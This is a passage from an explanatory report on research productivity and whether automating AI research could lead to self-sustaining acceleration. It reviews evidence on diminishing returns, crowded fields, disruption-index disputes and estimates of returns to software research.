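Chips are the most famous example of falling research productivity, but they have by far the mildest diminishing returns of the three. Research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of the technology, so it can fall quickly even when β is small if the technology is advancing quickly. Crop research lost productivity at a similar pace, though yields rose by only about 80% in forty years. Doubling yields at a constant growth rate would take between 8 and 39 times as many researchers.

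### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

Research effort grew exponentially in these cases, and so did chip density, crop yields and the productivity of the economy. If they had followed a logistic curve, their growth rates would have fallen towards zero near the ceiling, however many researchers joined. Chip density doubled 21 times over four decades without slowing, as Jones's model predicts for a growing workforce.

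There could still be a ceiling. Transistors can't shrink forever, and a limit far above the densities of 2014 wouldn't have shown up in the data, just as a distant ceiling doesn't show up in early paper counts. The growth also wouldn't have continued if the industry hadn't multiplied its research effort by 18.

Diminishing returns may also produce cycles instead of a smooth slowdown. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which existing knowledge makes discovery harder and old knowledge becomes obsolete. If existing knowledge makes discovery only moderately harder, growth settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth. If the effect is strong enough, new ideas can fail to replace obsolete ones, so the stock of knowledge drops below its long-run path. Discovery then becomes easier, knowledge overshoots that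 path, and the cycle can repeat. The parameter values behind the more complex cycles are a theoretical stress test and don't come from data. If such cycles did occur, people in a trough could easily mistake it for a plateau.

### Percentages, absolute steps and doublings

Bloom and his co-authors measure progress in percentages. In their 2017 draft, they admit that even the units of ideas are a problem, and they follow much of the growth literature in assuming that each idea improves productivity by a constant percentage on average. Equitable Growth's response, *Should-Read*, accepts that progress is becoming harder on this scale but asks why the scale should be the benchmark.

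For chips, the choice decides the answer. In 1971, a year of research added about a third of the existing density. In 2014 it added about a million times the 1971 density, with 18 times the researchers. The same history gives three different results:

- In percentages, each researcher achieved one-eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971.
- In transistors added to a chip, each researcher achieved about 165,000 times as much.
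- In doublings, nothing changed. Each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of density throughout.

Research productivity in crops has also fallen when measured in absolute gains. Yields grew by about 80%, so an annual gain of 1.5% added about 1.8 times as many bushels at the end as at the beginning. But research effort had risen at least sixfold, so each researcher added less than a third as much. Productivity fell in absolute terms across the economy too. If total factor productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, a 48-fold fall in percentage terms is still about a 16-fold fall in absolute terms. As technology improves, research productivity falls in absolute terms only if β is above 1.

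Measuring progress in percentages suits a question about sustained growth, because living standards or computing power can keep doubling only if percentage gains continue. Percentages are also the right scale for a feedback loop in AI research, where gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply the workforce. But we can't tell whether the loop would speed up just from a fall in research productivity measured this way, because that depends on r.

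### Whether spending is a good measure of effort

One way to estimate research effort is to divide spending by wages, but *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) adjusts spending for consumer prices instead. Skilled workers' wages can rise because the workers have become more capable, and dividing by those wages would remove this improvement from the measure of effort. Adjusting for consumer prices keeps it, which makes research effort grow faster and research look less productive, so the choice works against the paper's conclusion that ideas are not getting harder to find.

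Fort and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that average productivity falls as the number of researchers grows, because more people move into research from jobs that suited them better. That decline would be temporary, and it would be weak evidence about the supply of ideas.

Official surveys may miss some research because they concentrate on large manufacturers. The share of US patents held by manufacturing firms of all sizes fell from above 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s. Fort and colleagues therefore also estimate research effort from payroll at laboratories, engineering offices and other workplaces where innovation is likely.

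### The claim that growth became harder to find

Even with perfect figures for effort, the cause of the decline would still be uncertain. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without speeding up. This could be because the engine is reaching its limits or because the car is going uphill.

The post uses three parameters, β, λ and s, where s is the returns from ideas to output and can be low if regulation or culture slows adoption. In a steady state, measured growth equals sλ/β times the growth of research effort. US data put sλ/β at about a third, which fits a β of 3 with λ and s both at 1. It fits equally well if β and λ are both 1 and s is a third, in which case ideas are much easier to find but the economy makes poor use of them.

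Fort and colleagues tried to separate the two steps by using patents as a direct measure of ideas. They linked patents granted in the United States to census records of private employers from 1977 to 2021. As in the work of Bloom and his co-authors, research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among publicly traded companies, patents per dollar ended lower than they started, which may help explain why earlier studies of those companies found a decline.

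Patents could have multiplied because firms were protecting more trivial inventions. To check, the study also counts "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, and citations by other firms. Both rose relative to spending, though breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom, collapsed and then began to recover.

Patents also became more responsive to research spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% obtained about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase went with 4.6% more. These are correlations within firms over time, so something else could have raised both spending and patenting.

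Finally, Fort and colleagues found that an extra 10 percentage points of growth in a firm's stock of patents went with an extra 1.2 points of growth in sales per worker between 1977 and 1982, and 3.7 points between 2012 and 2017. Growth from other sources weakened after the early 2000s. The researchers can't identify those sources, but they suggest that firms may have become less able to benefit from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies exclude competitors.

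The Asterisk essay blames markets more directly. An economy's productivity is an average of its firms' productivity, weighted by market share, so it can stagnate while individual firms improve. Suppose two firms split a market equally and one is twice as productive as the other. If the better firm's share drops to 40%, average productivity falls by about 7%, enough to cancel more than four years of 1.5% annual growth. The essay cites Ryan Decker and others, who found that US firms' own productivity kept growing at its earlier rate while less productive firms gained market share. It also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who attribute most of the decline in business dynamism to lagging firms failing to catch up with the leaders.

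### How far the two accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement is again about units. Fort and colleagues divide the number of new patents by research spending, whereas Bloom and his co-authors divide a percentage growth rate by research spending. Suppose spending triples and patents per dollar rise by 50%, so that firms obtain 4.5 times as many patents a year. If the stock of patents has quadrupled in the meantime, its percentage growth rate is only about 1.1 times what it was, on three times the spending. Research productivity has then risen by 50% when measured in patents but fallen by more than 60% when measured in percentage growth.

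The 2017 draft assumes that each idea improves technology by a constant percentage. If the same were true of patents, the rising number of patents per dollar would contradict Bloom and his co-authors. If each patent instead adds a constant absolute amount, both results can be true. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents a year don't guarantee a higher growth rate of ideas, but they find that the total stock of patents has grown faster over the period, with large swings, which is some evidence against a steady decline.

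One of their own tests also points the other way. After allowing for each firm's research effort, they found a clear decline in average patenting over time in only two of 18 versions of the test. But one of those two is the most direct version, which compares patents granted with research spending. The number of patents granted grew considerably more slowly than the increase in spending would have predicted.

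Weak markets also seem unable to explain most of the fall in the longest record. If research had stayed as productive in percentage terms as it was in the 1930s, 23 times the effort would have raised growth from 1.5% a year to more than 30%. For weak markets to explain the shortfall, they would have had to waste nearly all of that growth. In their 2017 draft, Bloom and his colleagues addressed part of the market explanation by asking how much productivity growth comes from innovation and how much from moving resources between firms. They answered that reasonable adjustments wouldn't change their basic finding. The market explanation is more plausible for the slowdown of recent decades, which accounts for only a factor of about two in the 48-fold fall.

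This criticism is weakest for chips. Farmers may refuse to plant a better seed, which would hold down yields even if researchers kept inventing better seeds. Transistor density is much closer to a direct measure of what engineers can do. Fort and colleagues accept that returns can diminish as a technology matures, while basic research opens up new technologies. Their stronger criticism is that β needs a different value for each industry and period. It is hard to see β as describing a general law about ideas when it is 0.19 for chips and above 3 for crops.

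### What each account implies for automated research

If Bloom and his co-authors are right, automation has to more than offset a real decline in what each researcher can achieve. Their results don't show whether it can. Thorstad uses the eighteen-fold fall in chip research productivity as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but the same figures give an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware. An automated field with the r of crop research would slow down from the start. AI research could resemble either chip or crop research, so its own record matters more than an average over other industries.

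The blog post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas become harder to find but adds that people also get better at finding them. It treats the slowdown of the last fifty years as an aberration in a long history of acceleration. Automated research would be an unusually large improvement in the ability to find ideas, and could outweigh a moderate β for as long as the improvement continued.

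If growth, rather than ideas, has become harder to find, automated research could produce many more ideas without much effect on the wider economy, because firms would still have to adopt them and compete successfully. An AI company faces fewer of these obstacles when it improves its own algorithms, because it can use a better training method in its next model without first winning customers. On this account, AI research could accelerate well before economic statistics showed any change.

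Even then, the loop would depend on how much each new idea improves algorithms. As a rough illustration, suppose a company's ideas respond to research effort as patents did in the 2010s, so that λ is about 0.48. If each idea improves algorithms by a constant percentage, β is 0 and progress accelerates as AI labour grows. If each idea adds a constant absolute amount, β is 1 and r is only 0.48, so on fixed hardware each doubling of efficiency would take about 43% longer than the last.

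## What slows large fields, and whether AI relaxes it

Research can become less productive because the easy discoveries run out, which would slow any researcher, human or AI. It can also become less productive because scientists need years of training, can read only a fraction of what their colleagues publish, and tend to follow one another into fashionable subjects. Economists' estimates of β from past data combine all these causes. If these human limits account for much of β, automated research would slow down less than the historical record suggests.

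### The time it takes to learn a field

The more that is known in a field, the more a newcomer has to learn before adding to it. Benjamin Jones, an economist (not the Charles Jones who devised the idea production function), calls this the burden of knowledge. Researchers can train for longer, or specialise and work in larger teams, but either way each discovery takes more labour. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2005) found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors now do their best-known work later in life than their predecessors did a century ago.

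*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (Harrison, 2024) lists other signs from a review by the economist Matt Clancy. Academics publish their first solo paper later in life, inventors who work alone are less likely to hold patents in several fields, and teams and reference lists have grown. Clancy considers the evidence fairly strong overall, though patent data on inventors' ages are more mixed.

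Harrison then looked for the same signs in AI, using 5,186 papers from twelve long-running journals and conferences and 1,422 prominent papers from arXiv. The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose in both groups, but faster on arXiv. In a comment on the post, Aaron Scher explained this differently, saying that graduate students now have to produce more papers and can do so by collaborating. Harrison conceded that the original wording was too strong, but replied that academic customs can't explain why patent teams have also grown.

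A later start can't explain much of the fall in research productivity by itself. If a scientist who would have worked from 25 to 65 needs five more years of training, the career shrinks by an eighth, whereas Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity for chips fell 18-fold. Specialisation may reduce productivity far more, because specialists have to explain their work to one another and may miss connections that one person with both kinds of knowledge would see, but its effect is harder to measure.

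Automation relaxes this constraint more clearly than any other. A company trains a model once, and every copy starts with the same knowledge. The copies still have to read whatever appeared after their training, but this takes little computation. If a paper runs to about 10,000 tokens, reading 300 papers takes 3 million tokens, six times what Chan and colleagues estimate an AI system used for roughly a day's research. Six days of AI labour would then replace reading that might take a person a year or more, if the system understands the papers as well as a specialist does. Harrison, who credits Tom Houlden with the idea, concludes that forecasts may understate what AI can do if they treat it as a substitute for a human researcher who carries this growing burden.

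### Attention in crowded fields

A field can also publish more than its members can absorb. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that the most-cited papers become harder to displace as a field grows. The correlation between one year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25 when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000.

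Citations also become more concentrated as a field grows. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, and the share going to the less-cited half of the field had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%. In a large field, new papers rarely join the most cited. Those that do typically take less than a year, compared with about nine years in a small field. Less than a year is too short for readers to have found them gradually through other papers' references.

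Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms that slow large fields. Overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, so authors present their ideas as extensions of famous ones. New ideas also block one another when they arrive quickly, which they compare to sand falling on a pile. When grains fall one at a time, a single grain can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far.

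They also measured disruption, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the older work it drew on. The last column of the table multiplies the share of highly disruptive papers by the size of the field.

| Papers per year | Share that disrupt more than they build on earlier work | Share ranking in the top 5% for disruption | Number ranking in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
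| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

As a field grows, the share of its papers that are highly disruptive falls steeply, but their number still rises. A field that publishes a hundred times as many papers gets about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase. The returns to publishing more diminish severely, but large fields still produce new directions.

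Size may not be what slows large fields. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, discuss the possibility that young fields try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and grow because of it. They can't rule this out, but they find that size has an effect beyond that of time. Veteran scientists also cite famous papers more often once their field becomes crowded, which suggests that crowding itself changes how people read.

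AI could ease the shortage of readers. At an hour per paper, reading 100,000 papers a year would take about 50 people working full-time, and a company running many copies of a model could easily match that. But the copies could also write papers, and new ideas would interfere with one another more if they arrived faster. Anyone who still had to choose between research proposals would have more of them to compare in the same amount of time.

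This constraint is probably weaker inside an AI company than in published research. A team with a new training method can try it on a small model and measure the result, so the method can succeed without thousands of people noticing it. If the company keeps the method secret, though, researchers elsewhere may spend time rediscovering it.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

The measure of disruption that Chu and Evans used is a version of the CD index (for consolidation and disruption), which has since caused a long argument. For any paper, the index is:

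CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. If F is 7, B is 3 and R is 10, the score is (7 − 3)/(7 + 3 + 10), or 0.2. The index runs from −1 to 1. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

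Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reported in *Nature* in 2023 that both had become much less disruptive. In the physical sciences, the average score for papers fell from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of this fall to papers with no recorded references. For such a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from the 2023 study's charts, but they still counted towards its averages. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers that another database listed as having no references, and found that 93 did have them. These faulty records make up a larger share of the older literature,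 which makes early science look more disruptive than it was. Without the papers that scored 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank substantially.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of their critics' sample wasn't research. That fifth included millions of editorials and obituaries, along with *For Dummies* guides and *Captain Underpants* books, none of which had references in the first place. Such material fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010, enough to produce the trend that the critics blamed on faulty records. The critics' statistical model treats papers without references separately. When Park and colleagues reran it on the original data, the average score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010.

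*Nature* published the critique and a reply on the same day in August 2026. By then the critique's title claimed only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline, but VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, announced that almost all of the decline disappears. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, more than 100 other studies have found declining disruptiveness. Studies that use the same index can have the same errors, so the most useful are those that don't rely on citations.

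Both sides could be mostly right. A fall of 0.082 is statistically significant, but it is only about a fifth of the falls that the 2023 study reported for the physical and social sciences. This comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for changes in how people cite. Park and colleagues call the fall large because it nearly equals the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). But that gap is small on a scale from −1 to 1, which could equally mean that the index is a poor guide to importance.

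*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) describes another weakness of the index. Reference lists have grown, and a paper that cites 40 works instead of 10 gives later authors more chances to cite one of those works. B and R then rise, and the score falls, even if the paper is no less original. The Economist reported that Alexander Petersen and others who made this argument reanalysed the data and found that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015.

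The evidence most relevant to AI suggests that disruption is increasing. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology. Park and colleagues themselves mention several studies that found increasing disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. Even if science as a whole has become less disruptive, AI research may not have done so yet.

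A decline in disruptiveness would be a symptom of some other constraint, so automation could affect it only by changing that constraint. Automation could also distort the measurement. If AI systems read more widely than people and cite more of what they read, CD scores would fall without any change in the quality of the ideas.

### Depleted variety in computer science

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that a field can also run short of variety. Most economic models treat the difficulty of discovery as a property of the subject, and the only thing that matters about the researchers is how many there are. Lu and colleagues think it also matters how researchers are distributed across subjects. A breakthrough attracts people from other subjects, but the next breakthrough may need ideas from the subjects they left.

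They compare this with Tasmania, whose people lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing in the millennia after rising seas cut them off from Australia. In formal models, such losses happen when the pool of learners becomes too small. AI has an enormous number of researchers, but if most of them study the same thing, fewer people keep working on the alternatives.

Lu and colleagues analyzed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how concentrated the field's attention was by calculating a Gini coefficient for its most prominent keywords, where 0 would mean all keywords were equally common. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2025 it had reached 0.33. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to more than 55% over the same period. Across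 the full dataset, authors moved between AI, computer systems and theory 918,862 times, and 54% of those moves were into AI. Lu and colleagues describe the people who moved as mid-career, but by their definition of academic age, those most likely to move had published their first paper almost 32 years earlier.

To track the supply of ideas, they treat every noun in a title or abstract as one idea:

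- A noun is stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next.
- It counts as a new idea the first time it becomes stable.
- It dies after three years in a row without being stable, though it can come back later.
- The active ideas are all the nouns that have ever been stable, minus the dead ones.

They divide the record at 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet set off the deep learning boom, and again at 2017. In each period they fit a logistic curve, L(t), to the number of active ideas. From a certain year, s, they let the number drop below that curve:

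active ideas = L(t) × e^(−d(t − s))

Here d is the rate of decline. If d were 0.02, the number of active ideas would be about 10% below the logistic curve after five years.

Each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of active ideas, but the number later fell below it. The drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. Since large language models took off in 2022, the number has started to bend downwards before reaching its new ceiling. This is worse than ordinary saturation, because a falling number means old ideas become inactive faster than new ones appear.

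Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion. Their data for 2025 are also incomplete, because they downloaded them in December 2025, before the database could have included all of that year's papers. A noun is stable in 2024 only if ten papers also use it in 2025, so the missing papers would make some nouns fail the test. This alone could bend the curve downwards.

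The earlier curves are also uncertain. The formula has six adjustable numbers, and there are only six yearly counts from 2012 to 2017, so the estimates of the ceiling and the shortfall below it are unreliable.

A larger problem is that counting nouns doesn't measure what a field can do. "Attention" was an ordinary word long before it named the Transformer's central mechanism, so a count of single nouns could miss that invention. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with whole phrases, but a shrinking vocabulary can also be a sign of progress. If one general method replaces twenty specialised ones, twenty names may disappear from the literature even though the field can do more. The 700-fold reduction in GPT-2's training time came while these measures of variety were getting worse.

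Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The number of new ideas rose sharply as cryo-electron microscopy (which images frozen molecules) matured, then fell. It rose again, but less sharply, after DeepMind introduced AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. But the number of active ideas grew strongly after AlphaFold, apparently because it made dormant problems worth studying again. This supports the idea of cycles but also suggests that a breakthrough can restore variety.

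Automation could widen or narrow the range of directions that researchers explore. Suppose 1,000 researchers each choose one of 1,000 possible directions. If they choose at random, they cover about 632 of them. If 900 crowd into ten favourites and the other 100 choose at random among the rest, they cover only about 105. With the same preferences, 10,000 researchers would cover about 640.

Copies of a single AI model may well favour the same research directions, which would make the crowding worse than it is among people. But AI labour could also become cheap enough to make up for the waste. A company could also assign copies to unpopular directions, which human researchers often can't risk pursuing because, unlike the copies, they have careers to protect.

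### Review and judgement

A good idea may go unused if reviewers can't recognise it. Lu and colleagues collected 73,089 reviews of 26,731 submissions to 45 conferences and workshops from 2017 to 2025. On a scale from 0 to 5, reviewers' average confidence in their own assessments fell from 3.9 to 2.9. Lu and colleagues suggest that large numbers of newcomers have become reviewers, and that reviewers increasingly receive papers with AI methods they don't know well.

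They describe the 45 venues as evenly distributed over the period, but only one conference on their list, ICLR, has reviews from before 2021. Part of the fall could therefore come from adding venues where reviewers are less confident. Lower confidence also doesn't prove that reviewers make worse decisions, since some may have become more candid.

AI makes the shortage of reviewers worse as long as people do the reviewing. If a scientist starts writing three papers a year instead of one, and each paper needs three reviews, colleagues have to write nine reviews instead of three. The AI-generated spam at engrXiv adds to the load without adding any research. Code reviews at software firms also took longer after the firms adopted AI agents.

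Several major AI conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submit an average of 20 papers per round while the rest submit two. Those five would make up 5% of the reviewing capacity if everyone were equally available to review, but about 31% under a moderate version of the rule, before reviewers are matched to topics. The stronger the rule, the more the accepted papers clustered around the tastes of those five. The simulation is only an illustration, and its reviewers weigh their own taste more than seven times as heavily as quality. But if AI tools let some authors write far more than others, the rule would give those authors more influence over what the field accepts.

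AI reviewers could remove the shortage. But if most venues relied on one model, its preferences would affect nearly every decision, which could make the same problem more extreme.

Choosing between papers is one of the research tasks that require judgement. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: choosing a question, developing ideas about it, designing something to test, and testing it. They think AI has helped most with design so far, as when AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure. They expect people to remain necessary for tasks that involve understanding context, weighing conflicting aims or guessing at causes, especially where data are scarce.

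Agrawal and colleagues' model multiplies the productivity of the four stages, so slow testing lowers total output, but a tenfold improvement in design would still raise it tenfold. Under Amdahl's law, slow testing would limit the gain from faster design. Agrawal and colleagues also warn of bottlenecks at individual stages, which simply multiplying the stages probably understates.

They assume in their model that human judgement will remain necessary, but they don't rule out that AI will eventually match it. They treat matching it as hard for AI over roughly the next ten years. Claude Mythos Preview has already beaten people in a comparison of research decisions, so at least part of the gap may close sooner. However, picking the better of two next steps within a project is easier than deciding which project is worth starting.

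### What AI tools have done to science so far

Scientists have used AI tools long enough for some of these effects to show. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years sooner.

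More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI. Hao and colleagues addressed this by comparing scientists whose early careers were similar, and AI users still had an advantage. The comparison can't match people on ambition or access to funding, so AI may account for only part of the threefold difference.

As a group, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Hao and colleagues used another language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured the diameter of the region that a batch of papers occupied. The typical diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. Scientists who followed up on AI papers also engaged with one another 22% less.

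It is hard to tell how much the 4.63% matters beside a threefold increase in papers, because it measures a diameter rather than a number of topics. If papers varied along ten independent dimensions, a region with a diameter 4.63% smaller would have 38% less volume. The figure also compares AI papers with other papers from the same sciences, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers 4.63% fewer topics than it did before AI.

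In *Oil & Water?* (2024), Duede, Dolan and colleagues found a related pattern in roughly 80 million papers from 20 fields. The share of papers that engage with AI grew about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022, to nearly 9%. This share is much higher than Hao and colleagues' because it includes computer science and counts papers that merely discuss AI. Papers that engage with AI spread across more journals within each field, but their content became more like AI research in computer science and less like the rest of their own field. AI may therefore be creating a similar kind of research in many fields.

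### AI systems that choose their own questions

In nearly all the work Hao and colleagues studied, people picked the questions and used AI as a tool. Most of it also predates language models, although the early data on newer systems look similar. The study therefore can't show what AI systems would do if they set their own research agenda, but the cause of the narrowing gives some indication. Hao and colleagues found that the amount of AI research a topic attracted depended heavily on data availability and hardly at all on the topic's popularity, influence or funding. AI tools learn from examples, so scientists used them where examples were plentiful.

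A shortage of existing data should matter less in AI research, because researchers with enough compute can run experiments to produce the data they need. Research may instead concentrate on problems with clear scoring, because an AI system can check every attempt automatically. The system has less evidence for judging whether a whole approach is mistaken.

If AI systems preferred questions that are easy to score, AI research could speed up on existing benchmarks while neglecting the work that leads to the next paradigm. Progress would look excellent until the current approach stopped producing gains. A company could counter this by rewarding its systems for exploring unfamiliar directions, but somebody would still have to judge whether the exploration was any good.

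### Human and institutional constraints compared

| Constraint | Evidence | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning time | Prize-winning scientists and inventors are older than a century ago (Jones); AI papers have more authors and references (Harrison) | Removes most of it, since every copy of a trained model starts with the same knowledge |
| Crowded attention | Year-to-year correlation of the 50 most-cited papers rises from 0.25 to 0.74 as fields grow (Chu and Evans) | Eases the shortage of readers, but worsens competition between new ideas |
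| Less disruptive work | Disputed: mostly faulty records (Holst and colleagues) or a real decline that survives correction (Park and colleagues) | No direct effect, because it is a symptom of other constraints |
| Depleted variety | Active nouns in computer science fall below fitted ceilings, with little data since 2022 (Lu and colleagues) | Worsens it if copies share the same preferences; eases it if companies spread them out |
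| Scarce reviewers | Reviewers' confidence falls from 3.9 to 2.9, partly on data from a changing set of venues (Lu and colleagues) | Worsens it while people do the reviewing; could remove it if AI reviews well |
| Judgement about what to study | Mostly an assumption about what AI will find hard (Agrawal and colleagues) | Leaves it in place for now, though AI's research decisions are improving |
| Preference for convenient topics | AI users publish 3.02 times as many papers, but AI papers span a 4.63% narrower range (Hao and colleagues) | Has worsened it where people choose the questions; unknown where AI does |

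## How quickly returns fall in AI research itself

The value of r is about 5 for chips but at most a third for crops, so evidence from other industries doesn't show whether AI research would exceed 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware. Several groups have therefore estimated r for AI and related software. Their central estimates run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of the uncertainty ranges include 1.

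### Chess and other software

As with chips and crops, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, provided both are steady. These two growth rates are hard to measure.

The best data come from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises work by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho on Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish's developers publish their tests of proposed changes and estimate how many Elo points each update gains. The three researchers converted those points into the extra computing time needed for the same improvement, and measured effort by the number of tests. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1. If r is 0.83 and λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency on fixed hardware would take about 15% longer than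 the last.

For four other kinds of software, the only data on progress was an average rate of improvement over several years, and effort was measured by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. Each estimate of r started from a wide range of plausible values and was narrowed using, in effect, a single data point. All four central estimates were above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1.

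Efficiency also meant different things in these cases. In image recognition, it meant needing less computing power to train a system. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, it meant needing less experience. Neither measure determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight because the chess data are better.

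### Forethought's upward adjustments

Forethought gives more weight to image recognition, which resembles today's AI more closely than chess does. It then adjusts its estimate of r upwards for two reasons. Better prompting and fine-tuning multiply the benefits of better training, which could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency measures miss could plausibly double it again. These adjustments bring the range to roughly 1 to 4. Forethought lowers this to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, because researchers would have to work around a shortage of experiments.

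These adjustments are judgement calls, and they are large compared with the gap between the estimates and the threshold. They may also include progress while leaving out some of the work behind it. If efficiency growth includes gains from better prompting, the work of developing those prompting methods should be included in the growth of effort. r then rises only if that work had higher returns than the rest of the research.

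As an outside check, Forethought compares improvement in algorithms generally with growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the workforce grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. But nearly half of the families barely improved, and a national count of programmers is a poor measure of the effort put into any one family. Forethought has little confidence in this figure.

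### Counting computing power as research effort

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists the earlier estimates alongside new ones that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025. Measuring research effort by the number of papers, Ho and Whitfill estimated r at 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models.

The researchers doubted their own measure of effort. Language models rely on residual connections, for example, which let information skip past layers of a neural network and came largely from work on image recognition. A count of language papers leaves out that work, but a count of all AI papers would include much that never helped language models. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

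Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort at OpenAI. Each year after late 2022, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold, and algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. With staff as the only input, r would be about 1.3. If computing power is also included, weighted by its two-thirds share of research spending, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and r falls to 0.96.

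Holding hardware fixed lowers the returns further. With these weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, doubling AI labour alone produces only a third of a doubling in research effort. The loop then needs an r above 3, which is equivalent to dividing each estimate by three and comparing the result with 1. The results are 0.63 for language models, 0.42 for image recognition and 0.32 for the OpenAI figures, all well below 1. The reduction would be smaller if AI labour could replace experiments more easily. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily it can, but their results were inconclusive.

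The table shows the estimates before this division. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are 90% intervals, some are 95% intervals, and Forethought's are judgements.

| Subject | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | Epoch AI, reported by Forethought | 1.1 | includes 1 |
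| Image recognition | Epoch AI, reported by Forethought | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Epoch AI, reported by Forethought | 1.6 | includes 1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Epoch AI, reported by Forethought | 3.5 | includes 1 |
| Image recognition | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
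| AI software, with hardware growing | Forethought | none | 1–4 |
| AI software, with hardware fixed | Forethought | none | 0.5–2 |

### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates attribute the growth in efficiency to researchers. Some of it may have come from larger computers, because certain algorithms save more computing power when a company uses more of it.

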